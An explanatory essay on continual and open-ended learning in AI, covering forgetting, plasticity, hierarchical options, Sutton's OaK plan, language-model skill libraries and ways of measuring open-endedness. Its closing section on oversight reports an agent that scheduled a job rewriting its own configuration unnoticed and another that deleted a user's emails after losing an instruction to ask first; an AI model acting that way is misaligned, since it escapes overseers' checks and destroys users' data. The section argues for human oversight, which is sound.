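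Developers usually avoid the problem by training on old and new data together. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* compares this to relearning how to drive whenever one wants to learn something like parallel parking. If each skill needs one unit of data, and the learner repeats all its earlier data with each new skill, then 100 skills take 5,050 units of training instead of 100. In the break-even calculation, the recurring computation for new options would rise with every skill, until new skills took more computation than they saved.

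Khurram Javed, Richard Sutton's former student, describes another workaround in Sequoia Capital's 2026 podcast interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. The coding tool Cursor collects examples from many users and updates its autocomplete model on the whole batch. An agent with a single stream of experience has no such batch, and Javed warns that updating a whole model on one example at a time destroys what it learned before.

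Sutton calls forgetting "totally curable". The first part of his cure is to give every weight its own step size, so that most weights barely move when a new example arrives. The last row of the table shows the ideal result. *Step-size Optimization for Continual Learning* (Degris, Javed and colleagues, 2024) treats the step sizes as controlling which knowledge the network keeps. It shows that Adam and RMSProp, two common training algorithms, also adjust each weight's step size, but use a rule of thumb that doesn't account for the effect on the learner's objective.

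An algorithm called IDBD, which Sutton published in 1992, learns the step sizes instead:

ln αᵢ ← ln αᵢ + θ δ xᵢ hᵢ

Here αᵢ is the step size of weight i, δ is the current error, xᵢ is the input that the weight multiplies, θ is a small constant, and hᵢ is a fading record of recent corrections to the weight. The product δxᵢ gives the direction of the new correction. The step size grows when this direction agrees with recent corrections, because the weight has been moving too slowly, and shrinks when the corrections keep cancelling out.

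When the agent alternates between skills A and B, their corrections to the shared weight tend to cancel, so IDBD can learn to change that weight less. But if the agent practises only B for a long time, the corrections all push the weight in the same direction, and it moves. IDBD can therefore learn to protect an old skill only while the agent still gets some reminder of it.

Protecting learned skills too much is also harmful. Javed gives the example of people who lose the internal sense of where their limbs are. At first they can't walk, but over two or three years they relearn how by watching their feet. A learner that had permanently frozen its walking skill could not have made that change.

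### Loss of plasticity

Shibhansh Dohare, Sutton and others showed in *Nature* in 2024 that long training can damage a network's ability to learn new tasks. In one experiment, a network learned a long series of tasks, each requiring it to tell two kinds of photograph apart. Its accuracy on new tasks fell from 89% early in the series to 77% by the 2,000th task, about what a simple linear model achieves, even though the later tasks were no harder than the earlier ones.

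A network starts with random weights, so its units respond to different things. One common type of unit outputs zero whenever its total input is negative. If training changes the weights so that the input is negative for every example, the unit always outputs zero and training can no longer correct it. Other units become too similar to be useful separately. In Sutton's account, ordinary training introduces random variety only at the start and gradually uses it up.

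Dohare and colleagues' remedy, *continual backprop*, keeps replacing a very small share of the least useful units with new random ones. A new unit's outgoing connections start at zero, so it doesn't disturb the network's output at first. Training then determines whether it becomes useful. But a unit may look useless only because the agent hasn't needed it lately, and replacing the units behind a rarely used skill would restore the capacity to learn while causing more forgetting.

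*Using Partition-Tree Weighting and MAML for Continual and Online Learning* (Koop, Bowling and Johanson, 2026) presents a method that combines the predictions of several models, each trained on a different stretch of the data, and finds starting weights from which a model can learn quickly. The learner can therefore bring in a fresh model when the task changes, instead of relying on one that has trained for too long. The paper demonstrates the method on classification, where the learner doesn't have to explore or maintain options.

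### Limited capacity

An agent could prevent forgetting by freezing every weight that an old skill depends on, but if each skill froze a separate 1% of the network, no weights would be left to train after 100 skills. Sharing weights between skills would delay this without removing the limit. According to the big world hypothesis, there is always more to learn than an agent can hold. Javed argues that even the two largest systems in the world could not fully model each other, because each would be as complex as the other.

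The agent therefore has to choose what to keep. It can reasonably measure a skill's worth by multiplying the chance that a goal will need it by the practice it would take to relearn. A skill that takes 100,000 steps to relearn and helps with one goal in 1,000 saves an average of 100 steps per goal. One that takes 2,000 steps and helps with one goal in ten saves 200, so an agent with room for only one should keep the second.

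This calculation is hard in an open-ended stream, since new goals may require different skills from past ones. How often a skill is used directly can also be a misleading measure of its value. A learner in Crafter might rarely receive "collect wood" as a goal, but if it forgot how to do this, it could no longer make any tool that requires wood.

### Instability among options

In a hierarchy, the high-level policy has to learn what each option achieves while the option is changing. Suppose a door-opening option succeeded on 20% of its first 1,000 attempts and now succeeds 90% of the time. After another 100 attempts, its overall success rate is only 26%, so a high-level policy that relies on the full record will avoid an option that now works well. Counting only recent attempts updates the estimate faster but makes it noisier.

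Drappo and colleagues' alternating training eases this problem on a single task. But its phases keep getting longer, so an agent facing an endless stream of goals would have to wait longer and longer to adjust its options.

Changes in simple skills also affect the skills that call them. If a skill calls five others in sequence and each succeeds 95% of the time, the sequence succeeds about 77% of the time. If further training lowers each one's success rate to 85%, the sequence succeeds only 44% of the time, even though the program of the calling skill hasn't changed.

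An option's starting region can also shrink because the agent bases it on where the option has succeeded, and early attempts often fail. For example, a robot might try to open a door from across the room before it can walk reliably. After several failures, the agent decides that the option can start only beside the door. The robot later learns to walk well, but the agent never tries the option from across the room again, so it never discovers that the option would now work.

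Akhil Bagaria and colleagues identified this problem in 2023 and called it pessimism. Their method uses old experience to estimate how well the option's *current* policy would do from each state. It can also extend the starting region to states where the option has been improving, so that the option gets practice there. This applies learning progress to starting points rather than to goals.

Options can also become shorter until they last a single step. In the option-critic, which Pierre-Luc Bacon, Jean Harb and Doina Precup introduced in 2017, the agent learns when to end its options by trying to increase the task reward. Suppose continuing the current option is worth 9.9 and switching to another is worth 10. Switching carries no penalty, so the agent learns to end the option for a gain of 0.1. If it makes the same comparison at every step, it may switch constantly, and the hierarchy then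 behaves like a flat agent.

A later version penalizes the agent for switching options. With a penalty of 0.2, the agent would keep its current option in this example. But if the penalty is too high, one option may run for the whole task. Neither outcome necessarily reduces the reward on that task, because a flat policy can be optimal. The agent is at a disadvantage later, when a new goal requires part of the old behaviour and it has no separate option for that part.

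### Sutton's OaK proposal

Sutton's OaK architecture, short for "options and knowledge", is a plan for an agent that keeps building its own options. It starts with no knowledge of the particular world it will live in. NeurIPS's *The Oak Architecture* lists five steps, all of which continue throughout the agent's life. The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026) reports that Sutton illustrated the idea with a video of a baby playing with toys, and a rattle can serve as an example of the steps:

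1. **Build a feature.** The agent forms a new signal from what it observes, such as "the rattle is making a sound".
2. **Pose a subtask.** It sets itself the problem of making that signal occur.
3. **Learn an option.** It practises reaching for the rattle, grasping it and shaking it.
4. **Learn the option's model.** It learns to predict what state the option will end in, and how much reward and time will pass on the way.
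5. **Plan.** It uses these predictions to compare whole options without having to try them.

In Sutton, Precup and Singh's framework, planning can use the same update as the high-level policy, but with predicted outcomes instead of experienced ones. If shaking the rattle usually brings a parent, and a parent often brings food, the agent can work out that the rattle is useful when it is hungry.

The results of planning then feed back into the first step. According to The Decoder's *Richard Sutton says the AI industry has "lost its way"*, features that help with planning become the basis for more abstract ones. The feature "the rattle is making a sound" might contribute to "someone is paying attention", which leads to a new subtask, a new option and so on. Konidaris's robot went through a similar loop, but it was given five motor skills at the start.

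Sutton calls this open-ended abstraction, and according to The Decoder, only computing power limits it. The design supplies goals without a designer, and these goals build on one another, which is the kind of novelty that favours hierarchy most. But it creates a severe selection problem. An agent with 100 features can form 4,950 pairs of them. Pairing the original features and these new ones, 5,050 in all, gives more than 12 million candidates, each of which could become a subtask with its own option and model.

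Usefulness in planning is a sensible way to choose features, but the agent can measure it only after learning the option and its model, so it would have to guess beforehand which features are promising. The agent could also produce trivial variations, such as separate options for shaking a red rattle and a blue one, so a growing number of subtasks isn't enough to make it open-ended.

According to The Tech, Sutton names two necessary parts that don't exist yet: continual learning that doesn't fail through forgetting or loss of plasticity, and a way to generate new features from existing ones. He says he has no large-scale example of OaK to show mainly because reliable continual learning is missing.

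In the Sequoia Capital interview, Sutton adds that nobody in the field has yet learned a model and then planned with it. Taken literally, this is wrong, because DeepMind's MuZero learned models of Go and video games and used them to plan. Javed's narrower claim, that the field still lacks planning with abstractions the agent discovered for itself, is more defensible.

### What Oak Lab has published

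Sutton and Javed left the AI company Keen Technologies in July 2026 to found Oak Lab, which is working towards this architecture. Their long-term target is an agent with a trillion parameters that learns and plans in real time on 20 watts, about what a human brain uses. Javed concedes that this is impossible with current hardware, since even storing a trillion parameters in memory would probably take more than 20 watts. He thinks it could become possible in five to ten years.

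The Next Web's *The father of reinforcement learning is leaving Carmack* describes the lab's first research post, on separating signal from noise. Ordinary gradient descent attributes each error to all of a network's weights, so the network partly learns the noise. Sutton and Javed compared it with IDBD and NetworkIDBD, a new version for neural networks. Their methods learned the predictable pattern where noise overwhelmed gradient descent, and did so one step at a time, without storing old data.

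This result matters for the first of OaK's missing parts, because a learner that ignores noise is less likely to overwrite what it knows. The result doesn't involve constructing features, options or plans, so the claim that the full loop would keep producing useful abstractions is untested.

### Skill libraries for language models

Agents based on language models can keep many of their skills in a library outside the network, as programs or written advice. Adding a skill doesn't change the others, so a skill can stay unchanged for as long as it remains in the library.

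Guanzhi Wang and colleagues' Voyager (2023) was an influential early example. It played Minecraft by prompting GPT-4 to write short programs, and it stored each working program with a description of what the program did. For each new task, it retrieved the five programs with the most relevant descriptions, and GPT-4 could call them in the new program. Voyager found 63 different items in 160 rounds of prompting, 3.3 times as many as earlier agents of this kind. Without this library of stored programs, its progress levelled off in the later rounds.

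GPT-4's weights never changed, so Voyager could neither forget through training nor lose plasticity. It could also get better at writing programs only by having better examples to draw on. More recent systems both train the model and expand the library.

*SKILLRL* (Xia, Chen and colleagues, 2026) stores skills as short pieces of advice, each with a name, a principle and a description of when to apply it. One skill for household tasks, for instance, tells an agent that needs two objects to make sure it has the first before looking for the second. A stronger model, OpenAI's o3, writes the skills by examining successful and failed attempts. General skills go into every prompt, and the agent also retrieves up to six specific ones that resemble the current task. The model reads the advice but still chooses every action itself, so these skills are not quite options, because they have no policy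 or termination condition of their own.

During reinforcement learning, the system regularly checks the agent's success rate on each task category. If the rate is too low, o3 reads a sample of the failures and writes new skills or suggests changes to old ones. Over 150 training steps, the library grew from 55 to 100 skills. The following table gives success rates on ALFWorld, a text-based game of household tasks, and WebShop, a simulated online shop.

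| Version | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 89.9% | 72.7% |
| Library fixed at its initial skills | 84.4% | 70.3% |
| Without general skills | 76.8% | 61.4% |
| Without initial demonstrations | 65.2% | 46.5% |
| Full records of past attempts instead of skills | 61.7% | 50.2% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning, no library | 77.6% | 66.1% |

Adding skills during training raised success by 5.5 percentage points on ALFWorld and 2.4 on WebShop. Xia and colleagues give the skills too much credit when they attribute the whole 12.3-point lead over ordinary reinforcement learning on ALFWorld to them. Before reinforcement learning, o3 also demonstrated how to use skills, and without these demonstrations the agent with a library did worse than the one with no library. The main comparison doesn't include an agent that received demonstrations from o3 but had no skills, so some of the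 lead may come from imitating a stronger model.

The results don't show what would happen to a much larger library. ALFWorld has only six types of task, and training ended with 100 skills. The number of general skills rose from 12 to 20 during training. If it kept rising at the same rate, there would be about 800 after 15,000 steps, and every prompt would include all of them.

Retrieving the right skill would become harder too. Suppose each irrelevant skill has a 1% chance of looking more relevant than the right one. In a library of 100, about one skill would rank above the right one, so the right one would still be among the six the agent retrieves. In a library of 1,000, about ten would rank above it, and the agent would usually miss it.

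### Choosing skills and removing them

*ARISE* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) strictly limits the skill library and trains the model to manage it. The agent solves mathematics problems, and each skill describes a method in at most 220 characters. One skill is to rewrite both sides of an equation as powers of the same base and then set the exponents equal.

The same language model selects skills, solves problems and writes new skills. To choose a skill, it calculates how likely each skill's text is to follow the problem, and turns these scores into probabilities that add up to 1. It picks the skill with the highest probability, but if that is below 0.35, it solves the problem without a skill. After several attempts at a problem, it summarises the successful ones as a new skill.

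Only ten skills are active at a time, and up to 100 more wait in reserve. Each has a usefulness score u, which the agent updates after using the skill:

u ← 0.9u + 0.1r

Here r is the latest reward. The agent moves skills between the two groups and deletes reserve skills with low scores. *CODE-SHARP* evaluates skills before admitting them, while this system also keeps evaluating them afterward to decide which to keep.

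Near-duplicate skills can be a problem under the selection rule. If three active skills describe the same excellent method in slightly different words, each gets a probability of at most one third, which is below the 0.35 threshold, so the agent uses none of them. A larger active set would also take more computation, because the model scores every skill in it for every problem.

A correct answer earns 2 points with a skill and 1 without. Suppose that out of eight attempts, five succeed with a skill, one succeeds without, and two fail. The average reward is 1.375, so training discourages the unaided solution even though it is correct. The bonus therefore rewards using skills whether or not they were necessary. It still seems to have been worthwhile here, because when Li and colleagues removed it, the agent used skills on 31% of problems instead of 73% and became less accurate.

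On Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level problems unlike the training set, Qwen3-4B averaged 26.8% with ARISE. It averaged 23.9% with the same basic training method and no skill library, and 25.5% with the best method that had no library, only 1.3 percentage points below ARISE. In a separate set of tests, the full system scored 28.0%. The score fell to 26.3% when skills were chosen at random, and to 26.0% when the agent could not write new skills.

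Late in training, the library stopped growing while accuracy kept improving. Li and colleagues infer that once the library is good enough, choosing skills well matters more than having many of them. That is plausible for competition mathematics, where a modest number of methods may cover many problems. But the system was capped at 110 skills, so its library had to stop growing at some point. The experiment can't show whether 1,000 well-organised skills would have done better.

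An external skill library doesn't entirely prevent forgetting, either. The text of a skill stays the same, but the model interprets it using weights that training continues to change. After enough training on new tasks, the model might use an old skill badly.

### Learning from experience or from a pretrained start

The strongest reason to learn from experience is that some knowledge can't be learned any other way. Sutton points out that nobody teaches people which muscles to move. He says that if Javed copied his exact mouth movements, the sound would be different because their bodies differ. A robot can use written advice such as SkillRL's to secure the first object only if it can already grip the object.

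The same applies to problems that people haven't solved yet. Javed gives the example of a drone that navigates by echoes, as a bat does. Training it on artificial data would require experts who already knew what data to generate, whereas a drone that learned from its own flights could learn without them.

According to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents*, Sutton also argues that generative AI can imitate but can't evaluate its own outputs. SkillRL and ARISE avoid this problem because the game or a known answer determines whether an attempt succeeded. A learner that invents its own goals would need a reliable way to tell whether it had achieved each one, wherever its initial knowledge came from.

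However, a pretrained model lets an agent start with much of what people have already worked out. Alfred Lin, an interviewer for Sequoia Capital, remarks that human brains have hardly changed in 10,000 years, and that schooling gives people the knowledge of that whole period far faster than experience could. Without a pretrained model, the early part of a skill library would be very slow to build. The language-model agents have also already been built and show measurable gains, whereas OaK has no large-scale example.

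The two positions are closer than Sutton's criticism of language models suggests. He says that prior knowledge and learning should be "friends", and expects future robots to start as copies of experienced ones. Javed objects to developers stopping a model's learning when they release it, not to pretraining itself. After release, the model can adapt only through the text in its context. ARISE and SkillRL show that a library and a model's weights can improve together during training, and nothing in their design requires the learning to stop when training ends.

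Combining the approaches may still be difficult. Javed doubts that developers could simply start updating an existing language model with Oak Lab's algorithms, because these have to learn how each weight should learn while they acquire knowledge. He thinks a new foundation model would have to use them from the beginning. For now, an agent built on a current model can store new programs and advice outside the network, but changing the network itself still risks damaging its existing knowledge.

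## How to tell whether a learner is open-ended

An open-ended learner would keep learning new skills indefinitely, but researchers can observe it only for a limited time. A learner that has picked up new skills every week for a year might still stop. Researchers have several measures of open-endedness, but most support weaker conclusions than their names suggest.

### What a finite run can prove

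Novelty requires that, for an observer with a frozen model, every artifact is eventually followed by one that is harder to predict. A finite run can neither confirm nor refute this, because it doesn't show whether an artifact harder than any so far will appear later. A single artifact that doesn't get easier to predict with more history is enough to refute learnability, but no number of successes proves that the next artifact will also be learnable. An experiment can therefore show that a system is not open-ended in the strict sense, but it cannot prove that it is open-ended.

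Even refuting a claim of open-endedness takes care, because both conditions concern expected losses and one bad prediction may be due to chance. The number of comparisons also grows quickly. With ten artifacts, there are already 36 comparisons in which seeing one more artifact should have lowered the loss. If each has a 5% chance of a false alarm, and the comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one false violation is 84%.

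A workable substitute test for novelty is whether a frozen observer's losses keep setting new records until near the end of the run. But chance also produces records. When the observer watches television static, the loss on each frame fluctuates around a constant average, and the nth frame has a 1/n chance of setting a record. A thousand frames contain about 7.5 records on average, and the last hundred have a 10% chance of containing at least one. Records are evidence of novelty only if they are more frequent than chance would produce.

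Extrapolating from a curve is risky too. Suppose one system masters ten new goals a day forever, while another slows down so that its total after t days is 1,000(1 − e^(−t/100)), which never reaches 1,000. After ten days the totals are 100 and 95, and luck could easily explain the gap. After 300 days they are 3,000 and 950.

Finite tests are better suited to comparisons. Enhanced POET kept producing solvable courses long after the original POET had stopped, and this is true whether or not Enhanced POET would have continued forever. Experimenters can also investigate a plateau by enlarging one part of the system and checking whether the plateau moves, as the AdA researchers did with the task pool and the network.

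*A Procedure for Testing for Tokyo Type 1 Open-Ended Evolution* (Channon, 2024) sets out steps for testing whether an evolving system keeps generating useful novelty and growing in complexity. The last of its five challenges is to achieve faster growth in a system whose complexity already keeps rising as the experimenter scales it up. In earlier tests of Channon's own world, Geb, the complexity of the most complex creatures grew only logarithmically as the world and the creatures' permitted brain size increased together, so each doubling in size added about the same amount of complexity.

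### Counting environments and innovations

Enhanced POET counts new courses with ANNECS, the "accumulated number of novel environments created and solved". It excludes trivial and impossible courses, so the generator can't raise the count by producing them.

The count can still rise without the learner getting better at learning. Suppose a single learner faces 1,000 doors, each with ten buttons, and the right button for each door is random. At every door the learner starts with a 10% success rate and reaches 100% with practice. The count goes up by one with each door, although practice on one door doesn't help with the next, and it stops rising after the last door without slowing down first. In a population of specialists like POET's, a course can also count as new because none of the existing walkers can cross it, even if a single walker trained on several earlier courses could.

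Activity statistics, which Bedau proposed for artificial life, detect innovations that last. Each component of the system, such as a gene or a type of creature, has a counter that goes up while the component survives. Some components survive by luck, so the experimenter also runs a "shadow" version with the same rates of birth and death but no natural selection. If hardly anything in the shadow lasts 50 generations, a component that lasts longer in the real run is probably useful. A system reaches the highest class if new components keep passing this threshold and total activity keeps growing.

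The same method could apply to a skill library. The counter would record how often later skills call each skill, and the shadow would choose skills at random. But the result would depend on what counts as a separate skill. If the learner stores one skill for shaking a red rattle and another for shaking a blue one, both may pass the threshold. Geb scored high even though its creatures mostly chased one another, which illustrates the same weakness.

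### Held-out tasks

Many researchers test a learner on tasks it never practises. Rising success on these held-out tasks shows that practice on some tasks helps with others, which is close to learnability. Higher scores don't show novelty, though, and a fixed set of tasks has a maximum score. A learner that goes from 40 to 95 correct out of 100 in its first year can gain at most five in its second, however much else it learns.

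Replacing the tasks every year removes the ceiling but makes it hard to tell a better learner from an easier test. Experimenters can separate the two by saving old versions of the learner and testing them on the new tasks. Suppose last year's version scores 60% on last year's tasks and 30% on this year's, while the current version scores 50% on this year's. The new tasks are harder for the old version, as novelty requires, and the extra year of learning has helped, as learnability requires. This works only if the new tasks come from what the learner now encounters, because a test written by people partly measures how inventive they are.

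### People and language models as judges

Hughes and colleagues suggest asking people how novel and learnable the artifacts are, much as visitors to the website Picbreeder chose which computer-generated images to breed. People's predictions would give stronger evidence than their opinions. Researchers can't freeze a person's knowledge, so the experiment needs separate groups. One group might study the first 10 versions of an agent and another the first 50, and both would then predict how version 100 behaves. If the second group does better, the extra history helped. If the first group also finds version 200 harder to predict than version 100, and version 400 harder still, that is some evidence of novelty. Tiredness and forgetting could distort both results.

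Hughes and colleagues also propose language models as judges. A language model has the advantage that experimenters can restore exactly the same observer as often as they like. They can give it the first t artifacts as text and record

ℓ(t, T) = −log p(artifact T | artifacts 1 to t)

for every pair of t and T, which fills in the whole table of losses that the definition requires. But this loss tends to rise with the length of an artifact. A laboratory whose papers get longer every year could seem endlessly novel even if it had run out of ideas. Averaging the loss over the words removes this effect, but a brief discovery in a long paper may then hardly register.

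Asking a language model whether something is interesting, as OMNI does, avoids counting words, but the answer depends on the prompt and on the human writing in the model's training data. Developers may also replace the model partway through a long study, and artifacts could then appear less novel only because the new model has broader knowledge.

A third proposal is to use a simple online learning method, such as Follow-the-Regularized-Leader. At each step, this method chooses the predictor that would have done best on the data so far, with a penalty against extreme parameter values. Other researchers can reproduce its results exactly, but they reflect only the features that someone chose for it.

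### How ROTATE meets the definition

*ROTATE* (Wang, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) applies Hughes and colleagues' definition to its own training method. The method trains an agent, called the ego agent, to cooperate with partners it has never met, for example in a simulated kitchen. It alternates between training a new teammate that the ego agent works with badly but some other partner could work with well, and training the ego agent with all the teammates produced so far.

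The ego agent is the observer and the teammates are the artifacts. The loss ℓ(t, T) is the ego agent's regret after t rounds when it works with teammate T. This regret is the best return any partner could get with T minus the ego agent's return.

Wang, Rahman and colleagues argue that novelty holds by construction, because each new teammate maximises the ego agent's regret. But the regret is that of the current agent, and novelty has to be judged against a frozen one. Suppose that after round 5 the agent can take onions from its right but not from its left, and teammate 6 exploits this. While the agent practises with teammate 6, it gets worse at taking onions from its right, and teammate 7 exploits that. The frozen agent from round 5 would do well with teammate 7, because it can still take onions from its right.

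The measurements don't settle whether the learner is open-ended. In most of the six tasks, the highest regret in each round fell during training. This decline doesn't refute novelty, because regret compares each teammate with a newer agent, and the definition of novelty allows losses on the next artifact to fall. One foraging task has a maximum return of 0.5, so regret can't exceed 0.5 and any endless novelty would have to come in ever smaller steps.

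The paper's evidence for learnability is that the ego agent's average return with unseen teammates rises with training. For a fixed teammate, a higher return means lower regret. But the test teammates come from other training methods and handwritten rules, not from ROTATE's later rounds, and the average can rise while returns with some teammates fall.

One finding counts against strict learnability. Two of the 30 teammates in a foraging run did nothing, and no agent could earn reward with them. The ego agent's regret with these teammates was therefore zero from the start, and more experience could not lower it. The condition might still hold when averaged over many runs, because the same round could produce a working teammate in another run. A more direct test would be to save a copy of the ego agent after every round and pair each copy with every later teammate.

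ROTATE's success as a training method doesn't depend on whether it is open-ended. It achieved the highest average return with unseen teammates in five of the six tasks, compared with six other methods trained for the same number of interactions. Taylor (2020), in *The Importance of Open-Endedness*, discusses a similar case from artificial life, a paper about a simple evolving program that supposedly met every proposed requirement for open-ended evolution. The paper's author concluded that researchers should concentrate on defining complexity and diversity instead.

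### Whether a system can outgrow every measure

Stepney and Hickinbotham (2024), in *On the Open-Endedness of Detecting Open-Endedness*, doubt that better measures would solve the problem of detection. Any measure relies on a model of how the system behaves, and an open-ended system will eventually do something outside that model. They therefore recommend trying to understand the mechanisms behind open-endedness rather than only measuring it. They illustrate their argument by applying several measures to eight long runs of Stringmol, an artificial chemistry in which strings of symbols act on one another like molecules.

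Hughes and colleagues reply that measurement is important and is possible once researchers specify an observer. The observer keeps learning, so its model of the system can grow as the system changes.

This answers the worry about subjectivity better than it answers Stepney and Hickinbotham's objection. The observer's predictions can improve, but the observer must choose the loss in advance, and the system may start doing things the loss doesn't measure. For example, if an observer predicts only which items a Minecraft agent will craft, the loss won't change when the agent starts building mazes. If the observer predicts every pixel instead, the loss will reflect the mazes, but also irrelevant changes such as passing clouds.

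Researchers can keep the original measure and add new ones as they notice new kinds of behaviour, provided they report when and why they added each. But then no single number covers the whole run. Studying the system's mechanisms also helps, because it can reveal a limit before the system reaches it. For example, a generator with ten adjustable parameters will eventually run out of variety, even if every measure is still rising. But understanding a mechanism doesn't tell researchers how much novelty it has produced, so they still need a measure to check their explanation.

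### Children, adults and agents in Crafter

In *Intrinsically motivated humans and agents in open-world exploration*, Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2026) compared how people and artificial agents explore when nobody gives them a goal. They let 24 adults and 26 children aged 8 to 12 play a simplified version of Crafter for up to 20 minutes without showing them a score. They also trained agents for a million steps each. One type of agent earned rewards for visiting varied states, another for reaching unfamiliar ones, and a third for the game's achievements. A fourth acted at random.

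The researchers measured everyone's behaviour in three ways. *State entropy* measures how evenly a player spreads its time over different states:

H = −Σ p(s) log p(s)

Here p(s) is the share of time spent in state s. A player that divides its time equally among four states has an entropy of 2 bits. One that spends 97% of its time in one state and 1% in each of the other three has an entropy of about 0.24 bits.

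*Information gain* is based on how often a player has tried each action in each state. After N tries, the accumulated information is log(1 + N). With natural logarithms, the first try adds 0.69 and the tenth about 0.10. The researchers divide the total gained in a round of the game by the number of actions they counted in that round.

*Empowerment* measures control, as the most information that a player's choice of action can carry about what happens next:

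E(s) = max I(A; S′ | s)

The maximum is over all ways of choosing among the actions, I is mutual information, A is the action and S′ is the next state. Empowerment is 2 bits if four actions lead reliably to four different states, and zero if they all lead to the same state. *From Curiosity to Competence* (2025) gives the example of slippery ice, where empowerment is low because the agent can't control where it ends up.

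Adults did better than the two types of agent with exploration rewards on all five of the researchers' exploration scores, which included achievements and the share of the map visited. The adults took about 2,700 actions on average, while the agents had roughly 370 times as much practice. But the adults also had a lifetime of other experience, and more than half had played Minecraft. Children did about as well as the agents that sought unfamiliar states, and covered more of the map.

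Adults who unlocked more achievements had higher entropy, empowerment and information gain. Among children, this held for entropy and empowerment, but the link with information gain was weaker. Lidayan and colleagues suggest that children tried as many things as adults but were worse at guessing which would work. In every group, entropy rose quickly and then levelled off, while empowerment rose steadily. A learner might therefore benefit from seeking variety first and control later.

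The result for information gain has changed between versions of the study. A 2023 workshop version, *What can AI Learn from Human Exploration?*, reported a significant correlation with people's success at exploring. The later preprint, *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration* (2025), found no significant correlation, but the 2026 paper found one for adults. Lidayan and colleagues note that all three measures are sensitive to how one defines a state. Their definition included only what was directly ahead of the player, what the player carried and any gain in health or other needs, so it left out the player's position.

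None of the three measures detects open-endedness on its own. A player that watches static constantly visits new states, so its entropy and information gain can stay high although it learns nothing useful. Its true empowerment is zero, but an estimate from few observations can be far too high. If the player tries each of four buttons once and sees a different random picture each time, the estimate is 2 bits, which would mean perfect control. The estimate in the Crafter study also treats untried actions as giving no control and adds up empowerment over all states. Some of its steady rise may therefore come from players trying more actions rather than gaining more control.

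A learner can have high empowerment without continuing to learn. A person at a panel of switches can control every light in a building and have nothing left to learn about controlling them. A test of open-endedness should therefore measure how long empowerment keeps growing, and in a game with a fixed set of materials and tools, that growth must eventually stop.

Among ten children who talked to themselves while playing, those who expressed more goals, such as "I need meat!", also tended to reach more achievements per round (a correlation of 0.80). The sample is tiny, and successful children may have had more goals to talk about. Lidayan and colleagues leave a comparison with agents that set their own goals to future work.

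### Measuring what a hierarchy adds

A learner can be open-ended without a hierarchy, so showing that options help requires a separate experiment. It should compare a hierarchical agent with a flat one on the same stream of goals, with equal network size, tuning and help from any language model. The flat agent should also keep one network throughout. A second flat agent that sometimes repeats or commits to a behaviour for several steps would show whether exploration alone explains the hierarchical agent's advantage, as it largely did in Nachum and colleagues' experiments.

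Every step that the hierarchical or flat agent uses for learning should count, including failed attempts to discover skills and tests of skills that it later discards. Computation should be counted separately. If the skills come from a dataset or pretrained model, the flat agent should be able to learn from the same source.

The result can also depend on when the experiment stops. In this invented example, the steps for each goal include discovering new skills.

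| Goals | Flat agent, steps per goal | Hierarchical agent, steps per goal | Flat agent, total so far | Hierarchical agent, total so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 50,000 | 120,000 | 0.5 million | 1.2 million |
| 11 to 100 | 30,000 | 20,000 | 3.2 million | 3.0 million |
| 101 to 1,000 | 30,000 | 35,000 | 30.2 million | 34.5 million |

The flat agent would do better in an experiment with ten goals, but the hierarchical agent would do better in one with 100. By goal 1,000 the flat agent is ahead again, perhaps because the hierarchical agent's skill library has become hard to search. Plotting the training needed for each new goal would show this change much earlier than plotting the totals.

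An agent may also need fewer training steps per goal only because the goals are getting easier. To check, the experimenter can train a fresh agent on a sample of goals from different points in the stream. If the fresh agent needs 50,000 steps for goal 10 and 500,000 for goal 1,000, while the experienced agent needs 20,000 for each, then the experienced agent's earlier learning saves it more steps on the later goal. The fresh agent may never reach some late goals within the allowed number of steps, in which case the experimenter can calculate only the minimum number of steps saved.

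To test whether shared structure explains the hierarchical agent's advantage, the experimenter should vary how much structure the goals share. For example, each goal could combine ten sub-problems of similar difficulty, with none taken from earlier goals in the first stream, five in the second and nine in the third. If Klissarov and colleagues are right, the hierarchical agent's lead over the flat one should grow from the first stream to the third. If both agents improve equally, the shared structure helps learning in general and gives no particular reason to use options.

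Finally, the experimenter could remove the skill library halfway through some runs, leaving the agent's network unchanged. If the agent then needs hardly any more training to learn each new goal than it did before, the useful knowledge was mostly in the network. If it needs much more, the agent was relying on its options, although a flat agent trained from the start might have learned to manage without them.

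### When people can no longer follow

Hughes and colleagues argue that the human observer matters for safety as well as for measurement. People can supervise a system only if they understand at least part of what its new artifacts mean. As the artifacts become more complex, studying earlier ones may stop helping people understand later ones. Learnability then fails, so the system is no longer open-ended for them, and they can no longer give it informed guidance. Hughes and colleagues conclude that any open-ended system worth building should help its human observers keep understanding what it produces, for example by explaining its discoveries or by being designed to teach.

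*Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* also argues from novelty. If an observer stops learning at time t, some later artifacts will be harder to predict than anything the observer has assessed, so a safety check made at time t may not hold for them. Suppose an inspector estimates a 0.1% chance of serious harm from the skills an agent will learn next month, and approves the agent because the limit is 1%. With the same knowledge, the inspector might estimate a 5% chance for the skills the agent will learn two years from now. The agent would need new checks for as long as it kept learning.

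The paper cites a report that an agent called OpenClaw scheduled a nightly job that added new instructions to its own configuration file. Nobody noticed the resulting change in its behaviour for two weeks. In another case, an OpenClaw agent started deleting a user's emails after its software shortened a long context and dropped an instruction to ask first. The first case fits the argument better because the agent was changing faster than people were checking it. The lost instruction is enough to explain the second case without any novelty. Neither case shows that the agent was open-ended.

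The argument for repeated checks is sound, but an unpredictable system isn't necessarily dangerous. AlphaGo's moves became very hard to predict, but it could only place stones on a board. The paper acknowledges that novelty and learnability alone don't imply a loss of alignment with human values. The harm a system could do depends largely on what it can affect, and people can limit that without understanding every skill it has.

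People don't always need to understand an artifact to check it. A proof checker can confirm a proof that no mathematician can follow, and a test can show whether a robot's new grip breaks cups. Such checks cover only what somebody thought to specify, so they help less with unexpected side effects. Understanding may also come too late, since a system satisfies learnability even if the observer can explain each surprise only after the agent has acted.

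A system can keep running after people lose track of it, and it may still be novel and learnable for another AI system. It could therefore stop being open-ended for people without visibly changing. Regularly repeating the experiment with separate groups of people could warn developers of this. If people who had studied a year of an agent's behaviour predicted its next month no better than people who had studied a week, its overseers would have reason to slow it down or ask for better explanations. A library of named skills might help the overseers, but only if each skill still does what its name suggests.
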